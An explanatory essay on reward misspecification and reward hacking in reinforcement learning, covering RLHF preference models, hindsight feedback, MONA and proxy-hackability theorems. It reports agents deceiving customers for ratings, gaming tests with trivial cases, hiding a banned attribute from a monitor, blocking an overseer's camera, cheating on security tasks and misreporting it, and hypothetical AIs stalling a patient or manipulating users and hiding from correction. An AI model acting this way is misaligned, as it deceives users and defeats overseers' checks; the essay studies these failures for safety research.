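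The failure also occurs only if the agent looks far enough ahead. With the same three states, proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 20, and a discount factor γ of 0.95, staying in the intermediate state is worth 20 and always moving is worth about 23.4, so the agent goes on to the goal. With γ at 0.99, staying is worth 100 and always moving about 40.6, so the agent stays. Raising γ so that late harms count may therefore expose a fault in the proxy that a shorter horizon had hidden.

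Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real settings, where a proxy is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*. However, weaker kinds of conflation may have the same effect.

The boat shows why the definition is hard to apply. The boat finishes only once, while the targets keep reappearing, which resembles the two conditions. But circling in the lagoon doesn't bring the boat closer to finishing, and the points track a crude sign of progress rather than V*. The bicycle fits the definition somewhat better, since riding towards the goal does lead to it.

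### Why differences of value are safe

Adding V* to the reward can ruin the agent's behaviour, but the best policy stays the same if the reward instead includes the change in V* from one state to the next. The three-state example shows both effects. With ε = 0.01, M = 20 and the common state's value set to 0, the intermediate state has a value of 18.63 and the terminal goal has a value of 19.81. The shaping term uses γ = 1 because the agent maximises average reward.

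| Step | True reward | With V* of the current state added | With the change in V* added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Common to intermediate | 0 | 0 | 18.63 |
| Intermediate to intermediate | −1 | 17.63 | −1 |
| Intermediate to goal | −1 | 17.63 | 0.19 |
| Goal to common | 20 | 39.81 | 0.19 |
| *Average if the agent always moves* | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| *Average if it stays in the intermediate state* | −1 | 17.63 | −1 |

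The intermediate state is worth 18.63 because the agent can collect 20 on the step after next. If the reward includes V*, the agent receives credit for that 20 on every step it spends there, even if it never collects the 20. It receives the credit only once, on arrival, if the reward instead includes just the change in V*. Waiting doesn't change the value, so it earns no further credit, and returning to the common state subtracts everything the earlier steps added.

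Marklund and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent whose owner wants it to shut down. If the agent earns a reward at every step for being close to shutting down, it can keep earning rewards by staying on. An agent rewarded only for the undiscounted change in potential gets the bonus for each stage of the shutdown once, so it gains nothing more by staying at that stage.

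## Rewards learned from people, whose judgements include forecasts

Designers can put value into a reward without writing their goals as a formula, by learning the reward from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better example from each of several pairs. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and an agent learns to maximise it. But people judge behaviour partly by where they expect it to lead, and the standard way of fitting the reward doesn't account for this.

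### From choices to a reward

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. An annotator compared two clips of play, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and picked the better one or called them equal. A neural network learned from these answers to give each screen a reward r̂. If R̂(A) is the sum of r̂ over clip A, the network's prediction is

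P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R̂(A) − R̂(B)]))

If the two sums are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's sum is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts r̂ to make the annotator's actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that people compare clips only by the sum of rewards inside each clip, called its partial return, and ignore what might happen afterwards. Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

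Even if people do choose this way, their choices don't fully determine the reward function. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. A reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal therefore fits the choices exactly as well as a reward of +1 per step, but the first makes the agent hurry to the goal and the second makes it stay away forever.

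Perfectly consistent choices also make it impossible to infer how large the rewards are. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the safe option gives 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the win were only 9. In both cases, someone who always picks the clip with more reward prefers a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss. A learner can infer the size of the win only if people sometimes choose the worse clip, and do so more often when the rewards are close.

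### Three models of what people judge

Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage, but most people would prefer the second.

They propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best possible decisions. The measure is regret, the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

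regret = −[A*(s₀, a₀) + A*(s₁, a₁) + …]

A clip with no mistakes has a regret of zero, and each mistake increases the regret by the expected return it loses. People choose by the same logistic formula as before, with the sum of advantages in place of the sum of rewards.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest a third score, the bootstrapped return. It adds the value of the state where the clip ends to the rewards inside the clip:

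r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the final state, and V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong.

The example of the machine that wears out shows how much the choice of model matters. The table gives scores for three one-step clips, with γ = 0.9 and the final state's value discounted by one step.

| Clip | Partial return | Sum of advantages | Bootstrapped return |
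|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a good machine | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Running a good machine | 10 | −32 | 28 |
| Using a worn machine | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Each column ranks the clips differently. A person who judges by partial return prefers running to servicing 98% of the time. One who judges by advantage rates servicing a good machine and using a worn one as equally good, because neither operator made a mistake. One who judges by bootstrapped return ranks using the worn machine last of the three, because it earns little now and will later too.

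The second and third models differ most when people have false beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly thinks that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure. This person prefers clips in which the robot heads left. A program that fits the regret model using the true layout treats the person as knowing that layout too, so it infers a large reward on the left. The same would happen with a factory owner who prefers running the machine because they don't know about wear. If the other rewards are 6 and 2, the regret model fits this preference only if the reward for running is raised from 10 to at least 42.

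With the bootstrapped model, the false belief can go into V and leave r unaffected. V and r can be separated because V cancels when both clips end in the same state, so a choice between those clips depends only on r. Marklund and Van Roy proved that the learned r ranks whole futures correctly if people's choices between clips follow from their preferences over whole futures and some consistent set of beliefs about what comes next. Those beliefs can be false, but they must imply that the effects of any one clip eventually fade.

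One test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to go to one corner of a grid of 25 squares. One of them believed the robot could pass through the outer walls. The program recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Comparing only clips with the same final state made learning faster.

Their analysis covers each combination of how people choose and how the program interprets the choices. The table shows when the learned reward matches people's goals, given unlimited data.

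| How people choose | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes advantage | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By advantage | Only with correct beliefs | Only with correct beliefs | Only with correct beliefs |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does at least as well as the others in every row. It includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere.

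### What fifty people chose

Knox and colleagues compared how well partial return and regret explain human choices. They taught people recruited online to play a delivery game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. The instructions said that reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each square of road costs $1 or $2, and coins and roadblocks change that by $1. Participants practised the game, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

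They measured each model's average loss on choices it hadn't been fitted to. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, so regret predicted the choices better. Neither was very accurate, since a model would also get 0.57 by giving every actual choice a probability of about 57%. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because participants could answer "same" and no model can score better than 0.69 on those answers.

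A second test used pairs with the same difference in partial return. Participants still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. They were therefore considering something outside the clip. The test combined the values of the starting and final states, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

The regret model, which described people's choices better, also led to somewhat better behaviour. With small sets of preferences, it produced a near-optimal policy more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always produced one, although regret usually did slightly better. These results include a second batch of pairs that the researchers collected specifically to help partial return. Without that batch, partial return produced policies worse than moving at random.

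These participants had learned the rules and the rewards beforehand, so their forecasts were probably better than those of someone judging an unfamiliar task. The study gives good evidence that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it, but little evidence about how they judge when their beliefs are wrong.

### Advantage mistaken for reward

Most RLHF systems are still built on the assumption that people choose by partial return. In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues examined what such a system learns if people actually choose by regret. Both models of choice use a logistic function of the difference between two sums, so the fitting procedure is the same. In that case, the numbers that best fit people's choices are estimates of the optimal advantage, but developers use them as rewards.

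Using the estimated advantage as a reward does no harm if the estimates are exact, since the advantage is the true reward with ideal shaping added. But errors in the estimates can lead an agent that maximises its total reward to avoid ever finishing the task, or to finish it early, even by failing. The method is likely to produce one such error, because people's choices don't show whether a constant has been added to every estimate. As a result, the best actions may not score zero as they should.

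Knox and colleagues partly fixed this by letting clips continue after the end of the task, with extra steps that always earn zero. These steps give the program a fixed point of comparison. In 30 small grid worlds, adding them moved the estimate for the best action closer to zero for every amount of training data, though not all the way.

The same reasoning gives a new interpretation of how developers train chatbots. A rater typically compares two responses to the same message. The developers train the model to write responses that score highly, without adding up the scores of later turns in the conversation, which amounts to setting γ to 0 between turns. This would ignore everything a response leads to if the score were an ordinary reward. But if the score is an advantage, it already includes those consequences, though only as the rater foresees them, and choosing the response with the highest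 score is correct. Knox and colleagues suggest that treating the score as an advantage in this way may help explain why the method works so well.

### Value mistaken for reward

If people choose by bootstrapped return, the standard method can recover value instead. Marklund and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2, for rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state s₀, one leading to x and the other to y. Their scores are r(s₀) + V(x) and r(s₀) + V(y), where V already includes the reward in the state itself. A program that assumes partial return scores the same clips as r̂(s₀) + r̂(x) and r̂(s₀) + r̂(y). The first terms cancel in both cases, so the program matches people's choices exactly when

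r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y)

If a chain of such comparisons connects every state to every other, r̂ equals V plus a constant. The theorem already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons won't solve the problem and will only make the program's estimate of V more accurate.

Theorem 3 applies this to their example with a common state, an intermediate state and a terminal goal. Theorem 1 showed that even slight conflation ruins the outcome when the goal is rewarding enough and rare enough. With a reward learned in this way, the goal no longer has to be rare. For any ε between 0 and 1, an agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state and earns the worst possible true average, −1, as long as

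M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

This condition is easy to meet, since M only has to exceed about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With M at 20, staying in the intermediate state earns a learned reward of about 18.6 a step, compared with an average of 0.38 for moving on each time. This can happen even if the people who made the choices knew the environment perfectly and never made a bad forecast.

With longer clips, the program recovers a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. Marklund and colleagues expect the failure to persist, because even a small share of value causes it in their example.

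They also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might first ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then gradually lengthen the time. Experts comparing transcripts would approve of the first step because they expect it to lead to recovery. A system that learned to treat their approval as reward could keep asking for short periods of resistance without ever lengthening them, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end.

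### The agent at the top of the ladder

Marklund and colleagues see a real example in the Atari experiments. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Reaching the top is useful only as a step towards the key, but the agent could collect the learned reward indefinitely by staying there.

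The behaviour fits their theory, but forecasts by human annotators may not have caused it. In most of the experiments, a program stood in for the annotator and chose between clips by the game's true score. The agents with the worst failures learned from a reward network that Ibarz and colleagues had taken from their best run and frozen. Another possible explanation is that each clip receives a single verdict for all 25 steps. If clips that show the top of the ladder often also show the agent collecting the key, the network may assign some of the credit to the ladder.

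The runs with human annotators give more direct evidence. Although told to judge only what they saw, the annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Agents trained on human feedback did clearly worse than those trained on the program's feedback in *Breakout*, *Pong* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, though in *Montezuma's Revenge* this was partly because people penalised deaths and the score doesn't. Agents trained on human feedback did better in *Beamrider*, probably because the extra rewards for progress helped.

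Ibarz and colleagues found that such failures lasted only when they froze the reward network. When annotators kept judging new clips during training, they could mark down a behaviour once it became common, and the network learned to stop rewarding it. This works when people can recognise the failure, such as an agent standing on a ladder, in a clip shorter than two seconds.

### Showing people the outcome

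The methods so far accept people's forecasts and try to interpret them correctly. Another approach is to tell the judge the consequences so that no forecast is needed, as in the 2026 experiment with rewards written by language models. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to chatbots that give advice, and shows what can happen when the judge has to forecast.

In their main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot can see each product's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features and has one firm requirement. The customer's true utility is

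- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement
- the lowest price of any suitable product, divided by the price paid, for buying a suitable one.

Suppose the customer needs 8K resolution, and two of the televisions have it, at $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one gives about 0.77. Buying a television without 8K gives −1.

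In ordinary RLHF, the customer compares chatbots straight after the conversation, before finding out whether the product is suitable. With hindsight simulation, the customer makes a decision and learns the outcome before comparing them. In the partial version, they learn only about the product they bought. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b, a small open language model, in both ways. Satisfaction in the table is rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

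| Training with PPO | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met the requirement when they didn't or when the listing didn't specify. A utility of −0.71 means customers would have been much better off buying nothing. Training with hindsight made the chatbot more truthful, though an average utility of 0.18 is only a modest improvement on buying nothing.

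Liang and colleagues explain the difference by what the chatbot's words can affect. A false claim raises the customer's expectations, which determine the rating when feedback is immediate. The claim doesn't change the television, so it can't improve a rating that the customer gives after learning the facts. In the version published in 2026, they stress that this holds even if the AI simulates the outcomes with its own model of the world. That model may be inaccurate, but its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer.

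The training used another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people. It played the customer, compared the chatbots and, in the main runs, simulated the outcomes. As a check, the researchers gave each of ten scenarios to 30 people. The model's choice of the better shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

They then tested two finished chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8b, with 200 people. Each participant asked about a product, decided whether to buy it and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

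| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. The later ratings, the returns and the utility all favoured the chatbot trained with hindsight. The chatbots used answers written in advance and the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, but the differences are large for a study of this size.

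Hindsight helps only with what the evaluator gets to see. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot described the $950 one as the only suitable choice. The customer bought it and found that the racks did adjust, but couldn't tell from this that a cheaper model had them too. In a version where customers saw the facts about every product, satisfaction and utility were closer together, but nobody has such complete information outside a simulation.

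How far ahead the evaluator sees also matters. Liang and colleagues proved that if the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, the part missing from the comparison is at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ) times the range of the reward. For 50 steps and a range of 1, that limit is about 0.05 when γ is 0.9 but about 60 when γ is 0.99, so at the higher γ the bound guarantees very little.

### Training on approval, one step at a time

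Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take almost the opposite approach. They worry about agents that use several steps to make a bad outcome look good, in ways that no evaluator would notice. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the results of later steps out of the training signal. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest

r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

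A MONA agent picks the one with the highest

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can consult other people or other AI systems, but must not look at what happened after the agent acted. The agent learns with a discount factor γ of 0, so it gains nothing by preparing a trick that would earn reward later.

This means people must do the forecasting again. In the machine example, a MONA agent services the machine only if the overseer's approval favours servicing by more than 4, the same condition that the penalty c for wear had to meet. If the overseer doesn't know about wear, the machine will become worn, even if the agent could have found out about wear for itself.

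Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded the tests for being correct but not for covering the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored poorly on proper hidden tests. The MONA model had the same reward function but optimised each step separately. It earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

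In the second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to convey it through tone instead. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, its rewrite described the same finances more doubtfully. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

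Both of these tasks have only two steps. The third is a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The reward is 1 for each box in the hole, minus 0.01 for each step, so the agent can gain by blocking the camera with one box and pushing in both, as long as this takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimised. With accurate approval, an agent with a horizon of one step did the task as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, at some horizons the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

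The main drawback of MONA is weaker performance, because the agent won't learn any strategy that the overseer doesn't understand, whether harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would not have approved it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still manage with better monitoring.

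MONA also does not prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that checks for each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to choose the largest step they can evaluate accurately.

### Foresight or hindsight

The two approaches differ on what an evaluator should see. Farquhar and colleagues tested a form of hindsight on the loan task by replacing the approval for each summary with the result of a loan decision made by a frozen copy of the model. The summaries began to convey nationality again, because the frozen copy used their tone to make more accurate decisions. They argue that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

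That kind of judgement failed in the shop, where the shoppers' first ratings were nearly the same for a helpful chatbot and a misleading one. An overseer who relied on those impressions could not have told the two apart. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still gains by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

The two experiments differ in what the agent could influence. The shopping chatbot couldn't change how many pixels a television had, so the outcome was a fair check on its claims. The later loan decision used only the model's summary, so the model could improve the outcome by the means the designers wanted to rule out. Hindsight therefore seems safer when the evaluator can check a fact that the agent can't alter. But the dishwasher case shows that even this isn't enough if the agent can steer the customer's choice, because that choice affects which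 facts come to light.

An overseer can also forecast more carefully than a shopper who has just finished a chat. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets, tournaments or research projects to decide what to approve, since an overseer can wait during training for an answer that would come too late in ordinary use.

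## What happens when the reward is a poor proxy

Running a worn machine earns its owner 2 per step. Suppose the owner counts the items it produces, doesn't notice that most are defective, and sets the reward to 9. The rewards of 10 for running a good machine and 6 for servicing it are correct. Even if value iteration works perfectly, this one mistake is enough to produce a policy that ruins the machine.

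### One wrong entry

With γ at 0.9, a worn machine now appears to be worth 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. The values of the two choices for a good machine are

run: 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 91

service: 6 + 0.9 × 91 = 87.9

The second line assumes that the agent services the machine once and then runs it, which is the best continuation under this reward. The agent therefore runs the machine immediately. The owner's true return is 28, but it would have been 60 if the agent had serviced the machine.

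The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake. Each value satisfies its Bellman equation, and an agent that has learned these values has a TD error of 10 + 0.9 × 90 − 91 = 0 when it runs the machine and 9 + 0.9 × 90 − 90 = 0 on every later step. The agent does receive 9 a step, so more experience confirms the values it learned from the wrong reward.

If the owner sets the reward for the worn state to w, running the machine is worth 10 + 9w and always servicing it is worth 60, so the agent runs it whenever w is above about 5.56. The true reward is 2. Setting w to 5 does no harm because the agent still services the machine, but setting it to 6 makes the agent run the machine, which reduces the true return from 60 to 28.

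Checking a proxy reward against past records may not reveal its flaws. If a factory has always serviced its machines, none has ever been worn, so the proxy matches the true earnings in every record. The agent then chooses to skip service, the one action that leads to a worn machine, where the proxy and the true earnings differ.

### How far a small error can reach

The size of the proxy's errors limits how much true value the agent can lose. If the proxy never differs from the true reward by more than d on any step, replacing one with the other changes the value of any policy by at most d/(1 − γ), because the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). The agent picks the policy with the highest proxy value. The proxy may overstate that policy's value by up to d/(1 − γ) and understate the value of the best policy under the true reward by the same amount, so the true loss is at most 2d/(1 − γ).

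In the machine example d is 7, the difference between 9 and 2. The table compares the actual loss with the limit.

| γ | True return from servicing | True return from running | Loss | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 28 | 32 | 140 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 208 | 392 | 1,400 |
| 0.999 | 6,000 | 2,008 | 3,992 | 14,000 |

Part of the growth comes from larger totals, but the share of the return that the owner loses also rises, from 53% to 67%. The actual losses are well below the limit because only one entry is wrong. Losses come close to the limit when an agent chooses between the same two options on every step, the better option is truly worth almost 2d more, and the proxy underrates it by d while overrating the other by d.

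*Correlated Proxies* (2024) mentions earlier research on proxies that stay within a fixed distance d of the true reward. This distance is hard to know because it has to bound the proxy's error in every state the agent could reach, including states nobody has seen. A low average error on the available data is therefore weak evidence that d is small.

### Wrong reward or poor learning

An agent may also behave badly because it has learned badly. Jueng (2026) gives an example in *Q-Learning Lab* in which a poor reward and poor learning produce the same behaviour. An agent starts in one corner of a 25-square grid and should reach the opposite corner, which takes at least eight steps and gives a reward of 10. Each earlier step gives a reward of −0.1. Entering either of two pits ends the episode with a reward of −10, and the agent can reach one of them in four steps.

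Jueng first changed the pit reward to 5. With γ at 0.95, walking to the nearest pit is worth about 4.0 and walking to the goal is worth 6.38, so the optimal policy still goes to the goal. But the Q-learning agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs. It kept falling into the pits before it found the goal, so the goal's higher value rarely propagated back to the early squares.

With the pit reward at 20, all ten runs again ended in a pit. This time, ending there was optimal under the reward function, because the pit was worth 16.86 from the starting state. The optimal policy switches to the pit when the pit reward exceeds 7.774.

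The two cases need different remedies, because more exploration would help the first agent find the goal but would only help the second find the pit sooner. Jueng, who admits to first mistaking the case with 5 for reward hacking, calls it a failure of exploration. But the reward also contributed, since a reward can have the right optimal policy and still make that policy hard to learn. The same learning program found the goal when the penalty for a pit was 10.

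To tell the cases apart, Jueng computed the optimal policy for each reward by value iteration. This is easy with 25 squares but usually impossible in the large problems where designers most need the answer.

### When nobody can hack a proxy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe however well or badly an agent optimises it. They call a true reward and a proxy hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. An agent could then increase its proxy return and reduce its true return by switching from one policy to the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

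"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy trivial if it gives every policy the same return, which makes it unhackable but useless. It calls a proxy equivalent if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, which also makes it unhackable. The paper examines whether anything useful lies between the two, such as a simpler reward that leaves out some details.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is truly worth 1.

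- If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never prefers a worse set of rooms, though it sometimes calls two sets equal when one is better.
- If the proxy rewards only the attic, it prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, so it is hackable.

A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be safe or unsafe. If the true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though their true value is only 2.5.

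These cases are safe only if the robot never acts at random. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that always cleans the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. A robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads has 0.5 for both, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that in every environment with finitely many states and actions, a proxy is hackable over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

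The reason lies in the geometry of visit counts, the discounted numbers of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state. A policy's expected return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If policies can mix actions in any proportion, their visit counts fill a solid region. Policies with the same true return lie on one flat slice through this region, and the slices for different returns are parallel. Policies with the same proxy return also lie on flat, parallel slices. If the two sets of slices are even slightly tilted against each other, some small change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

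The same argument applies even if we consider only policies with near-optimal proxy return, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each of these sets still contains a small solid region.

For a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues concluded that a proxy between trivial and equivalent always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The machine shows why. Let x be the discounted number of times a policy runs a good machine, which is 1 if it does so at once, 0.9 if it services the machine once first, and 0 if it never does. When the owner writes w for the worn state, every policy has the return

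60 − (50 − 9w)x

Because only x varies, a proxy must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward, rank them all equally, or reverse the order. When w = 9, it reverses the order.

The theorem for finite sets offers designers limited help. Its proof starts from the true reward and gradually changes it until two policies tie, so a designer would already need to know the true reward to build a proxy this way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory to agents that use an inaccurate model of the world. It reaches a similar impossibility result but has no equivalent of the guarantee for finite sets.

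*Correlated Proxies* calls the definition of unhackability far too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues also call it arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or no learning program would ever find the pair. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing agent is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward would undervalue one.

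The theorem therefore can't show whether a particular agent will go wrong. It does show that a reward for a narrow task can't be simple and also never conflict with the broader things people care about. Skalse and colleagues suggest using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

### Stronger optimisation

Even a proxy that is almost always right can fail under enough optimisation. Suppose a chatbot writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One response in a thousand contains a trick that gives it a proxy score of 2, although its true quality is 0. The true quality of any other response is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the proxy measures it exactly.

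| Responses to choose from | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

At first, choosing from more responses improves both the proxy score and true quality. Beyond about 30 responses, the growing chance of picking one that exploits the proxy outweighs the benefit, and true quality falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

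Experiments have produced similar curves. In 2022 Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for several environments and trained agents on them. Skalse and colleagues report that the agents hacked the proxy in five of nine settings, so a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. In some of these experiments, as in some of the Atari ones, the true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed. A designer who watched only the early part of such a run would have had good reason to trust the proxy.

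In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested language models for a related behaviour. It gave them hacking exercises in which they had to find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. AISI counted a shortcut as cheating if it went outside the task or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives these cheating rates, each from 475 runs.

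| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

With 475 runs, each rate could easily be off by three percentage points, so the order of the three GPT models is weak evidence of a real difference between them. A reward that depended only on the flag would be the same whether the model cheated or solved the task properly. To tell the two apart, a designer needs other evidence of how the model got the flag, and the model's own account is unreliable. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

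AISI measured how trained models behave, so the rates don't show that a faulty reward caused the cheating. The researchers suspect that training techniques are the cause, according to CyberScoop. They also found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. This is compatible with the table of responses and tricks, which is about how hard a program optimises one fixed proxy. Developers of newer models may also have removed some of the faults in their rewards. Even at a constant rate, cheating could do more damage as models find more effective ways to cheat.

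### Measured outcomes and user feedback

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that designers should rely more on measured consequences. They criticise training in which an expert judges an action before anyone knows its result, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards such as exam results, energy consumption or carbon dioxide levels, which come from the agent's environment. People can provide grounded rewards too. Somebody who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which tells the agent more than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

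No single measurement covers everything a user wants, so one proposal is a reward function that adapts to the user's goal. A neural network would take in what the agent does with the user and the environment, and would select or combine signals to suit that goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For "help me learn Spanish", it might return exam results.

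The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. The agent would learn from plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback would determine which measurements count. The agent would take over the designer's task of forecasting, instruments would do much of the measuring, and the user's reactions would gradually set the weights.

Silver and Sutton argue that letting people's concerns change the reward would also make agents safer. If an agent with the goal of making paperclips began to worry people, its reward would change before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with the way people revise the goals they set for each other when someone games the system. They also say that agents with long-term goals give people fewer chances to intervene, and that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

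Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, agrees that powerful future AI may learn mainly from experience, but argues that this plan would make it dangerous. The AI could raise the user's recorded step count by strapping their tracker to a paint shaker, and their hours of sleep by drugging them. To improve the result of an exam five years away, it could get money by any means available and bribe the examiner. If the reward included the user's satisfaction, the AI could earn more reward by forcing or manipulating the user into expressing satisfaction.

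In his view, adjusting the weights does not solve this problem. If the network can choose among rewards built from 100 measurements, and each of those rewards leads a capable enough AI to do harm, the designer has only built a "100-dimensional snake pit". Suppose a step counter records 10,000 steps a day when a user walks and 100,000 when it is attached to a paint shaker. Any positive weight on steps favours the shaker, and a weight of zero gives the AI no reason to encourage walking, so the designer needs a better measurement.

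Silver and Sutton could reply that the user will notice the shaker and complain. Byrnes accepts that developers routinely fix agents by this kind of trial and error, but he expects it to work only until an AI can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, for instance by hiding its behavior.

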